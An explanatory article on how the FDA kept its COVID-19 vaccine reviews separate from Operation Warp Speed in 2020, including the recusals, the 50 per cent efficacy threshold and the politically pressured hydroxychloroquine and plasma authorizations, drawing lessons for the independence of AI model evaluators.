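# Keeping AI evaluators independent of deployment programmes: lessons from the FDA and Operation Warp Speed

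## What the FDA, Operation Warp Speed and AI evaluators do

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines and vaccines may be sold in the United States. In 2020 it had to judge COVID-19 vaccines while other parts of the same government were paying companies to produce them as fast as possible, through a programme called Operation Warp Speed. The FDA's commissioner said the agency "drew a bright line" between the two jobs. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models before release now face similar pressure. The companies that build the models want them on the market, and the governments that employ some of the testers also promote AI.

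An accelerating programme, such as Operation Warp Speed, is an organised effort by a government or company that succeeds if a product gets into use quickly. An evaluator tests the product and reports whether it is safe enough. A regulator is a public body with legal power to permit, refuse or withdraw the product. Separation means rules that stop those pushing for release from controlling the evaluator's staff, standards, money, information or verdict.

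### How the FDA judges a vaccine

A company needs a licence from the FDA to distribute a vaccine across state lines, and the product must be safe, pure and potent. The agency can later suspend or revoke the licence. Most of the evidence comes from trials in people, which the company usually runs and the FDA oversees. The FDA's *Vaccine Development*, a guide for the public, describes three phases:

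- Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 generally healthy volunteers. Researchers raise the dose step by step, watch for bad reactions and look for early signs of an immune response.
- Phase 2 involves hundreds of people in varying health. Researchers compare doses, record common short-term side effects and measure the immune response, typically against a control group.
- Phase 3 involves thousands of people. Researchers count cases of the disease among those who got the vaccine and among those who got a placebo or other control, and they look for rarer side effects.

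The company then files a biologics license application (BLA), which contains the trial data and details of how and where it will make the vaccine. A team of FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and inspectors weighs the vaccine's benefits against its risks for the people who will receive it. The agency sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice in a public meeting, but it does not have to follow that advice. Even after licensing, the manufacturer cannot ship a batch until the FDA releases it.

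In an emergency there is a quicker route, the emergency use authorization (EUA), which temporarily permits the use of an unapproved product. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, the cabinet member above the FDA, must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* (2020) then sets four main criteria:

1. The agent behind the emergency, here the virus, can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
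2. Taking all the available scientific evidence together, the FDA can reasonably believe that the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing that disease.
3. On the same evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
4. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The EUA standard for effectiveness is that a product "may be effective", whereas ordinary drug approval requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) describe the EUA as having a "low statutory bar to market". The statute mentions well-controlled clinical trials, but only "if available", so the FDA can lawfully authorize a product that has never been through one. The law also sets no minimum number of studies. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities*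 (2017) confirms that an EUA requires a lower level of evidence than approval, and leaves the agency to judge each product case by case.

An EUA is also easier to lose than a licence. It lapses when the Secretary's declaration ends, and the FDA may revoke it once the criteria no longer hold. The agency expects a vaccine maker with an EUA to continue its trials and apply for a licence.

For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for far more than the statute does. The FDA (2020) announced on 6 October that an EUA remained a different standard from approval, but that either route would require data showing that the vaccine was safe and effective. In practice that meant phase 3 results. The agency had already recommended in June that a vaccine should cut the risk of infection or serious illness by at least half compared with a placebo. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained*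 lists the safety requirements: at least a month of follow-up after the full course for well over 3,000 vaccinated people, and a median follow-up of two months in the phase 3 trial. A licence application usually includes six months of safety data. The FDA was strict partly because vaccines go to healthy people, for whom it tolerates less risk than for the sick.

The FDA set out these demands in guidance, which is not legally binding. The agency could therefore decide for itself whether to require a successful phase 3 trial or accept the statute's lower standard, that a vaccine "may be effective", so its independence mattered more in 2020 than it would have under a stricter statute.

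The FDA also advises companies, before they apply, on what evidence a product will need. Under the 2017 guidance, this technical assistance is separate from the FDA's decision, and the agency's review of an early submission does not indicate whether the product will qualify.

### Operation Warp Speed: risking money to save time

A new vaccine has typically taken ten years or longer to develop. Companies spend much of that time limiting their financial risk. Peter Marks, who directed the FDA's vaccine centre, called ordinary vaccine development a "highly de-risked activity", according to the American Medical Association. Companies pay for the next stage only once they know the product is likely to work, and they expand manufacturing just as cautiously.

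Operation Warp Speed, a partnership of the US health and defence departments, took over that financial risk. Its goal was 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The steps stayed the same but ran in parallel, and factories started industrial production well before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a candidate failed its trial, the government would have paid for unusable doses, but doses of a successful vaccine would already be available. *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), says the method "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk".

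The programme backed different technologies so that one scientific or manufacturing failure would not end the whole effort. By October 2020 it was supporting six candidates. The table shows the total awards that HHS had announced for each by then.

| Developer | Announced support | Doses | Start of phase 3 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | up to $2.46 billion | 100 million | 27 July |
| Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline | about $2 billion | about 100 million | not yet begun |
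| Pfizer, with BioNTech | up to $1.95 billion | 100 million | 27 July |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | 100 million | September, in the UK |
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | about $1.46 billion | 100 million | 22 September |
| AstraZeneca, with the University of Oxford | up to $1.2 billion | at least 300 million | 31 August |

Together the agreements covered some 800 million doses against a target of 300 million, which suggests how much failure the planners were prepared for. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Federal Efforts Accelerate Vaccine and Therapeutic Development* (2020) that the programme had obligated, or legally committed, at least $10 billion to the six candidates by 15 October, and that the total could reach $18 billion if the government took up every option. HHS reported that by the end of October it had obligated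 $13.3 billion for vaccines of all kinds and spent about $1.3 billion of that.

The size of the trials supports HHS's claim that the product risk did not rise. Pfizer enrolled 43,000 people and Moderna 30,000, while an ordinary phase 3 trial may have a few thousand. The length of follow-up does not support it, because two months of safety data cannot reveal a harm that appears in the fifth month. Keeping product risk from rising also depends on a regulator that remains free to refuse, even when the government has already paid for the doses and so has a strong reason to want approval. Pfizer's contract, for example, provided for delivery in the United States only if the FDA authorized or licensed the vaccine.

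The fact sheet lists the programme's partners inside HHS as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institutes of Health and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, an office that funds emergency medicines. The FDA is not among them, but leaving it off the organisation chart was not enough to separate running the programme from authorizing its products. The Secretary of HHS co-chaired the board of Operation Warp Speed and also held the legal power to issue EUAs, which the FDA's commissioner exercised by delegation. The statute also requires the Secretary to consult three officials, where feasible, before an authorization. These officials had no veto, but all three headed bodies that took part in the programme.

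### Who evaluates AI models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. Methods include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before a model is released.

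Three kinds of evaluator test AI models. Company staff test their own employer's models, with the closest access to them and the least independence from the people who want to release them. Outside organisations test models when a company invites or hires them. Some now do so as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff; Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such arrangements in September 2026. The third kind is government bodies, such as the American CAISSI, a division of the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) gives its full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny. Other countries have institutes too, and ten of them have taken part in joint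 tests.

An evaluation ends with a written finding, which should be narrow. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that it should name the exact version tested, the uses it covers and excludes, the safeguards in place and whatever the evaluators did not examine. It should not carry over to the developer's other models or to an updated version of the same model. Some of these authors work for evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in demand for the service. The process is roughly similar to the FDA's batch-by-batch release of vaccines, except that an AI company can change its product without seeking approval.

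AI evaluators also have no agreed pass mark. In June 2020 the FDA told vaccine companies that their products should cut risk by at least 50 per cent. Kalkar and colleagues note that US state and federal authorities have yet to settle or harmonise the criteria for AI. An evaluator can report what share of hacking tasks a model completed, but the reader may still not know whether that share is too high.

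### Five questions about separation

"Independent" is an easy word to claim. Adan and colleagues tie it to something observable: evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers, data and money. For comparing a vaccine regulator with an AI testing team, five questions do most of the work:

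1. Who appoints the evaluator, and who can dismiss it?
2. Who sets the standard, and when?
3. Who pays?
4. Who controls access to the product and publication of the findings?
5. Who can override the verdict?

It matters who appoints an evaluator, because a developer who can choose among evaluators can choose a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and the auditors. In government, the problem is more often that one official holds two roles. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the official formally withdraws from decisions where the roles conflict. The FDA relied on recusal in 2020.

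When a standard is set matters as much as who sets it. The FDA published its 50 per cent threshold in June 2020, before the first of the programme's phase 3 trials began on 27 July, so nobody could suspect the agency of fitting the threshold to the results. In AI, the company being evaluated often picks the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating an approach the company has already selected.

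Industry funding alone does not determine whether reviewers are independent. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, but a company that dislikes the agency's reviewers cannot go to another agency for US approval. When an AI company commissions an outside evaluation, both it and the evaluator know that it can hire someone else next time.

The two fields differ most on access. A vaccine maker gives the FDA its data because it cannot sell the vaccine otherwise. AI evaluators mostly depend on the developer's goodwill, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers who withheld details of their models or allowed very little time for testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that a company cannot narrow them once the evaluators find something worrying. Government testers can also lack control. In a 2025 joint exercise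 on AI agents, staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and were credited as co-authors, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Control over publication matters too, because an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to publish may end up reporting only to the developer.

That leaves the override, a superior's decision to release a product against the evaluator's finding. The FDA can refuse a product, while most AI evaluators can only report their findings. Even the federal government's framework for testing the most advanced models, which the White House finalised in August 2026, is voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This difference makes an override at the FDA easier for outsiders to see. To get an unlicensed vaccine past reluctant FDA scientists, someone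 with legal authority has to issue an authorization, and the statute requires prompt publication of a notice giving the reasons. An AI company may be able to release a model over its evaluators' objections without any such authorization or notice.

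## How the FDA separated itself from Operation Warp Speed in 2020

The FDA worked out its separation from Operation Warp Speed in one week of May 2020. The White House first put two of the agency's most senior officials in charge of parts of the programme, which left almost no separation. Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, changed the arrangement twice that week.

### Two officials with two jobs

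President Trump unveiled Operation Warp Speed on 15 May. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, led it with Gustave Perna, an army general. Two FDA officials worked under them. Peter Marks directed the agency's biologics centre, which reviews vaccines, and would also lead the programme's work on vaccines. Janet Woodcock directed the agency's drug centre and would also lead the programme's work on treatments. Marks had spent the previous few months helping to set up the programme, according to BioCentury's *Woodcock steps away from CDER for Operation Warp Speed*.

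The appointments meant that the same person could help choose which vaccine received public money and then rule on whether it worked. Florko (2020), in *Amid conflict-of-interest criticisms, top FDA officials recuse themselves*, reported the first objections. Michael Carome of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that such ties could undermine the integrity of the FDA's reviews. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, thought regulators had no place in an effort "that prioritizes speed in its very name". Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research was happy for FDA staff to tell companies what data they would need, but she worried that the agency had already lowered its standards for tests and drugs during the pandemic, and that a poorly tested vaccine could do more harm than good.

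On Sunday 17 May, Hahn told FDA staff by email that Marks and Woodcock would take no part in reviewing COVID-19 products. Officials who have spent months getting a vaccine funded want it to work, whether or not they stand to earn anything. FDAnews' *Top FDA Directors Recuse Themselves From COVID-19 Product Review Decisions* called the recusals somewhat surprising because federal rules already barred both of them from holding financial interests in the companies the FDA regulates, but those rules did not address this non-financial conflict.

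Both directors would still lead their centres, so recusal would not change the chain of command. Marks would not decide on a vaccine, but the people who did would work for him, and reviewers who wanted to refuse one would have to disappoint their boss.

Hahn separated the programme and FDA jobs on Friday 22 May, Inside Health Policy reported. Marks left the programme and returned to the biologics centre full time. Woodcock stayed with the programme and temporarily gave up leading the drug centre, where her deputy, Patrizia Cavazzoni, became acting director. Marks's recusal ended with his programme role, and former senior FDA leaders strongly approved of the change, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Staff Shakeup*.

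The separation was clearer for vaccines than for treatments. Woodcock's temporary post was in Hahn's office at the FDA, one level above the centre she had left. Hahn said her work complemented the agency's own scheme for speeding up coronavirus treatments. In September, while still in that post, she joined Marks and six other senior officials in a published statement defending the FDA's independence, Pharmaceutical Executive reported. Readers could reasonably have wondered whether she was speaking for the FDA or Operation Warp Speed.

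Marks returned to the FDA with no waiting period and resumed overseeing the review of vaccines from a programme he had helped to design. The programme announced its agreement with AstraZeneca that same week, so it was already choosing companies to back while he held both jobs. A stricter rule would have barred him from overseeing the review of any candidate he had helped to select, but it might also have left the FDA without its top vaccine regulator in that year's most important reviews.

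### Why Marks went back

Accounts of Marks's departure differ. The official reason, given in a memo to FDA staff, was that the White House had by then assembled enough other experts. Marks gave the same explanation in public and told BioCentury that the project was "now in great hands". *FDA Leadership Shifts to Advance COVID-19 Treatments* (Wechsler, 2020) attributes the change to the conflict of interest, citing concern about keeping the funding of promising products separate from their final approval.

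*US Food and Drug Administration struggles to remain independent* (Owermohle, 2020) gives a less amicable account. Three people familiar with a meeting of the White House coronavirus task force said Marks clashed with Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, over how the government was ranking potential vaccines. Two of them and a health official said Marks soon decided he would be more useful running the office with the final say on vaccines than serving on a political team. One administration official called the memo's explanation "nonsense" and said Marks "quit in disgust".

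Marks's statements on the record were all friendly, and everyone who described a quarrel did so anonymously. Three people reported the clash with Birx, but only one reported the disgust. The accounts are compatible, since Marks could have fallen out with Birx, seen the problem with holding two roles and believed that Slaoui's team would manage without him. When Representative John Sarbanes suggested to Hahn in June that a senior FDA official had left over political pressure to approve vaccines, Hahn assured him of the agency's independence without addressing the reason.

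If Owermohle's sources were right, the best part of the separation was partly luck. Hahn's plan of 17 May allowed Marks to keep both jobs, and he left one of them only after a quarrel, or at least a change of mind.

### Why recusal needs a deep bench

Recusal works only if someone else can do the recused official's job. Companies developing COVID-19 products could no longer ask Marks or Woodcock for their views on review matters. In a smaller agency, their recusals might have stalled the work or left it to people who were not ready. FDA experts quoted in Pink Sheet's *Woodcock, Marks Recusals From COVID-19 Product Reviews 'Protect FDA's Reputation'* expected little effect on reviews, because both centres had a "deep bench". When Cavazzoni took over the drug centre, for example, she had three other deputy directors to support her, covering regulatory programmes, regulatory policy and clinical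 science.

Hahn told Congress that the FDA had more than 17,000 employees, but whether recusal works depends on how many of them know enough to lead a particular review and are senior enough to make others accept an unwelcome decision. If an agency has only one such person and that person has a conflict of interest, it must either let them lead the review anyway or assign it to someone who lacks the necessary knowledge or seniority.

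Substitutes can have conflicts of interest too. Cavazzoni had held senior drug-safety posts at Pfizer and Sanofi, whose vaccines the programme later supported. Her centre did not review vaccines, which limited the problem.

### What Hahn told Congress

Hahn had no formal post in Operation Warp Speed and would not make its decisions or recommendations, but he would still take part in its discussions, according to Pink Sheet's *Hahn Pledges FDA Independence While Maintaining Role On Warp Speed*.

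Hahn told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 June that the FDA drew "a very bright line between Operation Warp Speed and all of our sponsors", according to the official transcript, *Oversight of the Trump Administration's Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). Williams's press report, *Hahn Vows Regulatory Independence From Operation Warp Speed*, has the shorter version, "drew a bright line". Sponsors are the companies that apply to the FDA, so read literally, Hahn's statement put the line in the wrong place, between the programme and the companies it was funding.

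Hahn also said that he, Marks and Cavazzoni took no part in the programme's decisions, and that the FDA gave it the same technical assistance it gave all sponsors. He did not include Woodcock, since she was working for the programme. The table shows the division of work as Hahn described it in 2020 and, according to GAO, who signed the contracts.

| Matter | Operation Warp Speed | FDA |
|---|---|---|
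| Choosing which vaccines to fund | Decided | Took no part |
| Contracts and advance purchases | Health and defence department offices signed them | Took no part |
| Trial design, number of participants, endpoints | Planned trials with the companies | Advised, as it did for any company |
| Published guidance | Had the same text as every company | Wrote it |
| The programme's internal discussions | Held them | Hahn could join |
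| Reviewing the data and authorizing a vaccine | Took no part | Decided |

The FDA needed to stay out of choosing vaccines for the programme because the choice depended partly on speed and volume. According to GAO, the programme's leaders looked for good early data, but also for candidates that could enter phase 3 trials by the summer or autumn of 2020 and whose makers could produce more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. Speed and volume were sensible criteria for a purchaser, but they don't show whether a vaccine is safe, and a reviewer who had already backed a candidate on those grounds would have found it harder to reject it later.

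Technical assistance was the most common form of contact between the FDA and Operation Warp Speed. At the June hearing, Hahn said it covered trial design, the number of participants and the endpoints, which are the outcomes a trial measures, such as confirmed infections. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease scientist, told the same hearing that the trials would share endpoints, laboratories and a safety monitoring board so that researchers could compare the results. Such advice commits the FDA to some extent. It can hardly object later to an endpoint it told a company to use, but it can still find that the vaccine failed.

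Hahn's participation in the discussions is harder to defend. Pink Sheet called his approach less black and white than that of other FDA officials, and reported that some people worried about blurred lines. A commissioner who attends the programme's discussions learns which candidates the government is counting on and how soon it wants them, even if he never votes. In defence of the arrangement, Pink Sheet noted that commissioners play a limited part in reviewing specific products. That defence is reasonable for an ordinary licence, which the centres handle, but much weaker for an emergency use authorization, because the power to issue one had been delegated to the commissioner.

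### A pass mark before the results

On 30 June, the FDA published the guidance that contained its 50 per cent threshold, *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). This was a week after the hearing and four weeks before the first phase 3 trials.

The threshold had two parts. Besides the 50 per cent for measured efficacy, the lower end of the statistical range around that figure had to be above 30 per cent, as Mezher (2020), in *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*, reported. Efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevents:

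efficacy = 1 − (rate of disease among the vaccinated ÷ rate of disease in the placebo group)

If two equal-sized groups have 20 cases among the vaccinated and 40 among those on placebo, efficacy is 50 per cent. But with so few cases, luck could explain much of the difference. The lower end of a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 14 per cent, so the vaccine fails. With 100 cases against 200, efficacy is still 50 per cent, but the lower end rises to about 36 per cent and the vaccine passes. The second part of the test therefore stopped a company from winning approval on a small trial with a lucky result.

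Publishing the number also made it harder for anyone to lower the standard quietly. If a vaccine had been 35 per cent effective and the White House had still wanted it authorised, the FDA would have had to abandon its threshold publicly. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, declared that anything less than the guidance would jeopardise public confidence in a vaccine (Office of Nancy Pelosi, 2020). By September the makers of four candidates had published their trial protocols, so outsiders could compare the companies' definitions of success with the FDA's.

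The 50% effectiveness threshold seemed to set a precedent, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*. For the time being, the FDA also ruled out accelerated approval, which can be based on a substitute measure, such as antibody levels, instead of cases of disease prevented.

The June guidance still had gaps. It was only a recommendation, and the FDA later replaced the 50 per cent figure with a request that efficacy results be "appropriately justified". Its safety requirements were also weaker than those the FDA later set. Fox (2020) reported in *Coronavirus vaccines need to have 50% efficacy or better, FDA says* that participants needed three to four weeks of follow-up. The guidance was mainly about licences. The FDA said it might grant an EUA once a company had demonstrated safety and efficacy, but it published detailed terms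 only in October, after a dispute with the White House.

### One superior over both sides

The rules of May and June 2020 applied to people at Hahn's level and below. Above him, Alex Azar, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, oversaw both the FDA and Operation Warp Speed.

Azar and the defence secretary co-chaired the programme's executive board, which gave guidance on projects and tracked progress towards milestones. A senior leadership team advised the board. According to GAO, the team consisted of Slaoui, the chief adviser; the chief operating officer; the directors of the programme's five areas of work; and the deputy chief of staff for policy in Azar's department. Azar was also Hahn's direct superior, and Hahn issued EUAs under power delegated by the health secretary.

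Delegation is a weak basis for independence, because whoever delegates a power can usually take it back. On 15 September 2020, Azar needed only a memo to the heads of his department's agencies to withdraw a different delegated power. He rescinded all earlier delegations of rule-making power, including the one under which the FDA had been issuing its own regulations, and reserved to himself the authority to sign any rule that would normally require public notice and comment.

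The department said that the secretary's signature would reduce its legal risk, because some people had challenged its rules in court, arguing that the wrong official had signed them, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Secretary to Sign All Rules in Bid to Stem Litigation* (2020). Azar's chief of staff, Brian Harrison, called the change "housekeeping" and said that it would not affect how the FDA handled COVID-19 vaccines. Becker's Hospital Review reported that former senior officials suspected Azar of wanting to take power away from Hahn and to signal to the president that the FDA would produce no surprises before the November election. According to FDAnews, William Schultz, a former general counsel of the department, was "baffled" by the timing, 45 days before the vote, though he thought the new signature more symbolic than necessary.

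Harrison was probably right about the memo's direct effect. The memo covered rules, and neither the guidance that contained the FDA's vaccine standards nor an EUA was a rule of that kind. But anyone at the FDA who read the memo could see that the secretary needed only his own signature to take back a power the agency had been using. In September 2021 the next secretary, Xavier Becerra, restored the agency's rule-making authority by revoking the memo as it applied to the FDA. He did so through a notice, HHS's *Food and Drug Administration; Delegation of Authority* (2021), which a later secretary could presumably reverse in the same way.

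Azar's department had intervened more directly elsewhere when it moved to deregulate laboratory-developed tests, which laboratories design for their own use. Inside Health Policy reported that seven former FDA commissioners had written in a newspaper article that this decision was one of several eroding public confidence in the agency and threatening its ability to base decisions on science.

Hahn was also exposed to pressure from the White House. At the June hearing he said that he had felt no political pressure over any decision and promised to tell the committee if he did. By October the president, his son-in-law Jared Kushner and his chief of staff, Mark Meadows, had all telephoned Hahn to urge faster emergency authorizations, according to two senior officials quoted in *How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* (Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues, 2020). Azar had questioned Hahn's motives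 in conversations with the White House. The White House said that it had always encouraged the FDA to follow the science.

Hahn responded by adding another layer of separation: from about the end of August, he asked that all White House calls come to him instead of his staff, which he described as putting a "cocoon" around the agency. This protected the reviewers from the callers, but it also directed all the pressure at the one person in the FDA who held the power to issue emergency use authorizations, and whom the president could fire.

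## Two emergency authorizations under political pressure: hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma

By the time Hahn asked for White House calls to come only to him, the FDA had already issued emergency authorizations for two treatments that President Trump wanted. The first, in March 2020, was for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. The second, in August, was for convalescent plasma, the antibody-carrying liquid in blood donated by people who have recovered from COVID-19.

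Most of the evidence about the pressure comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, whose Democratic majority published its findings in 2022. The majority had a political interest in embarrassing the Trump White House and chose which emails to print. But it quoted emails, text messages and an interview with Hahn at length, and these are stronger evidence than its commentary.

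### Thin evidence and a reluctant applicant

On 19 March, with Hahn beside him at a press conference, Trump said that hydroxychloroquine "could be a game changer". Two days later he tweeted about a French study and called for the drug to "be put in use IMMEDIATELY". The study had 36 patients and was not randomized. The researchers measured how much virus the patients carried over six days, which does not show whether they got better.

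On 28 March, the FDA issued the EUA for hydroxychloroquine and the closely related drug chloroquine. It covered drugs from the national stockpile for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. In its authorization letter, the FDA (2020) cited "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". Besides the French study, its reviewers had laboratory results showing that the drugs acted against the virus in cells, a brief report on 100 patients in China and the treatment guidelines of several countries. Based on other viral illnesses, they reasoned that reducing the amount of virus might reduce disease. *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021) also cites a randomised pilot study of 30 people, which found little or no effect.

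All this might barely meet a legal standard that requires only that a product "may be effective". The drugs were also familiar, although their known risks included dangerous heart rhythms.

Rick Bright, who directed HHS's Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), made the formal request reluctantly. According to BioPharma Dive, Bright said that Robert Charrow, the department's top lawyer, had directed him on 23 March to make chloroquine widely available through an expanded access programme, which gives patients unapproved drugs outside a trial. Bright worried about side effects on the heart and about factories in Pakistan and India that the FDA had not inspected, so he worked with Woodcock, who still headed the FDA's drug centre, on an authorization that would limit the drugs to hospitals. According to Parasidis and colleagues, he stated in the application that BARDA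 was applying only because it had been told to.

If Bright's account is right, the EUA was a compromise meant to prevent something looser, and Woodcock helped shape a request that her own centre then had to judge. AP (2020) reported that in May Bright filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that the government had moved him to a lesser job for resisting pressure over the drug. HHS later settled with him (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director*, 2021), but the settlement is not a finding that his allegations were true.

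The FDA's review of the evidence became public only after BuzzFeed News sued for it. BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA’s authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020) reports that the agency relied on "minimal data" and that its review did not address the alleged pressure. The EUA came nine days after Trump's "game changer" remark, and the timing hints at political influence, but no document published so far shows an FDA reviewer changing a conclusion because of that remark.

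### Why the FDA revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorization

On 15 June, BARDA, now led by a different official, asked the FDA to revoke the authorization, and the FDA did so the same day. In the memo attached to its revocation letter, the FDA (2020) explained what had changed.

Part of the original case for hydroxychloroquine had rested on a faulty comparison. Laboratory studies had measured the concentration of drug needed in the fluid around infected cells to block the virus. Researchers had then compared that figure with the drug's concentration in the lungs, which is high because the drug builds up inside cells. The FDA's pharmacologists argued that the figure should be compared with the concentration of free drug outside the cells, which is roughly the level in blood plasma. On that basis, the authorized doses were far too low to work against the virus, and doses high enough to work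 would have been toxic.

Better trials had also arrived. In one, researchers randomly assigned 150 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine with standard care or to standard care alone, 75 in each group. Well before the 28-day endpoint, 53 patients in the drug group and 56 in the other had tested negative for the virus. A much larger randomised trial in the United Kingdom found no benefit for deaths, length of hospital stay or the need for a ventilator. Another trial, in the United States and Canada, found that the drug did not protect people exposed to the virus, according to CIDRAP's *FDA revokes emergency use for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine*.

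### The campaign to bring hydroxychloroquine back

Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, wanted the decision reversed. He told Steven Hatfill, a medical academic whom he had brought into the White House as a volunteer, to draft a new EUA request. Hatfill wrote it in late June and passed it to doctors at the Henry Ford Health System, a hospital group in Detroit, to submit as their own. He instructed one of them, "NEVER mention the White House together with my name." On 2 July he told the same doctor that he needed the signed request within the hour.

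Henry Ford submitted the request on 6 July, asking the FDA to authorize the drug for prevention and early treatment, a much wider use than in March. The hospital group had just released its own study that appeared to show a benefit, and Trump praised it on Twitter the next day. Other scientists quickly criticised the study for errors and bias. Hatfill meanwhile wrote an online petition to "keep pressure on the FDA" and counted about 8,000 signatures.

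The FDA refused the request on or around 10 August. Three senators then demanded an explanation, in a letter that Hatfill appears to have edited. One of them, Ron Johnson, met Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, and afterwards told Navarro and Hatfill that Meadows would ask Azar "to issue whatever approval HHS can issue". That would have overridden the FDA, and Azar, who had delegated the EUA power, could have attempted it. But the campaign failed, and in September Hatfill called for Hahn to be fired.

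The emails are strong evidence that White House staff prepared the request and hid their part in it. Hahn told the subcommittee that Navarro's pressure had been inappropriate, but his testimony is weaker evidence because he was recalling conversations two years later and had his own reputation to protect. We can only infer how far Trump directed the campaign. Hatfill boasted of "a backchannel" to the president, but he may have exaggerated his access.

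### Convalescent plasma and the convention

The FDA was initially more open to plasma, which doctors had used against other infections and generally considered safe. According to Hahn, the agency struggled to persuade universities to run randomised trials. In April it set up an expanded access programme with the Mayo Clinic instead. The programme could treat many people quickly, but everyone in it received plasma, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

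By the end of July the FDA was preparing to authorize plasma in about the second week of August. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other officials objected that the evidence of benefit was too weak, and the FDA decided to gather more. Hahn recalled Collins telling a White House meeting that the president had expressed "dismay" at possible NIH roadblocks. The subcommittee cited press reports that Trump had told Collins "you doctors are killing me!" and wanted the authorization by Friday 21 August. The Republican National Convention, which would nominate Trump for a second term, opened the following Monday.

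The FDA did not authorize plasma that Friday. On Saturday, Trump accused the FDA on Twitter of delaying vaccines and treatments until after the election, and tagged Hahn's account. Hahn called him that afternoon and said the agency was close to a decision or had made one. The FDA issued the EUA on Sunday 23 August, and Trump, Azar and Hahn announced it at a hastily arranged press conference.

The pressure probably did more to cut short the FDA's delay than to change its view of plasma. Some FDA officials had favoured authorization before the NIH objected, and on the Friday, before the tweet, Peter Marks had told Hahn that he expected an analysis of new plasma samples by Sunday. The documents therefore do not quite show that the tweet produced the authorization. Cutting the delay short still mattered, because the FDA was using the time to look for better evidence.

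### How 35 per cent became 35 lives

On Saturday evening, Marks emailed Hahn that the analysis had found "a 35% improvement in survival" after seven days. The figure was for patients under 80 who were not on a breathing tube and had received plasma rich in antibodies within three days of diagnosis, compared with patients who had received plasma containing fewer antibodies.

At the press conference, Hahn turned this into a claim that of 100 people with COVID-19, "35 would have been saved" by plasma if the data held up. He had confused a relative reduction with an absolute one. The absolute reduction is the difference between the two groups' death rates. The relative reduction is that difference as a share of the comparison group's death rate. Vaccine efficacy is also a relative reduction.

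Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients given the weaker plasma die within a week. A relative reduction of 35 per cent would cut the deaths to 6.5, so the stronger plasma would save 3.5 people in 100, or about one in every 29 treated. If 20 in 100 died on the weaker plasma, the stronger plasma would save seven. Hahn's figure of 35 in 100 would be right only if all 100 died on the weaker plasma.

Marks's phrase had made the mistake easy to make. The death rate had fallen by 35 per cent. Survival cannot rise by 35 per cent if 90 patients in 100 already survive, because that would mean more than 121 survivors. Hahn repeated the wording to his staff on Sunday, writing that he liked "35% increase in survival". Emily Miller, a political appointee whom the FDA had made its media chief days earlier at the White House's insistence, advised him to "phrase it in real language" and to keep the message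 positive.

The claim would have been unsupported even with correct arithmetic, because comparing strong plasma with weak plasma cannot show that either is better than no plasma. Trump nevertheless said that plasma "has proven to reduce mortality by 35 percent", and an official FDA account tweeted that it had helped 35 per cent of patients.

Scientists objected at once. On Monday, Hahn apologised in a series of tweets and acknowledged that the figure was a relative reduction, not an absolute one. He told the subcommittee that he had not cleared the apology through the usual channels. Neither Trump nor Azar corrected his own statement. Hahn also moved Miller to another post. HHS soon told the FDA to cancel its contract with the consultant who had advised Hahn to apologise. The subcommittee called this possible retaliation but did not establish a motive.

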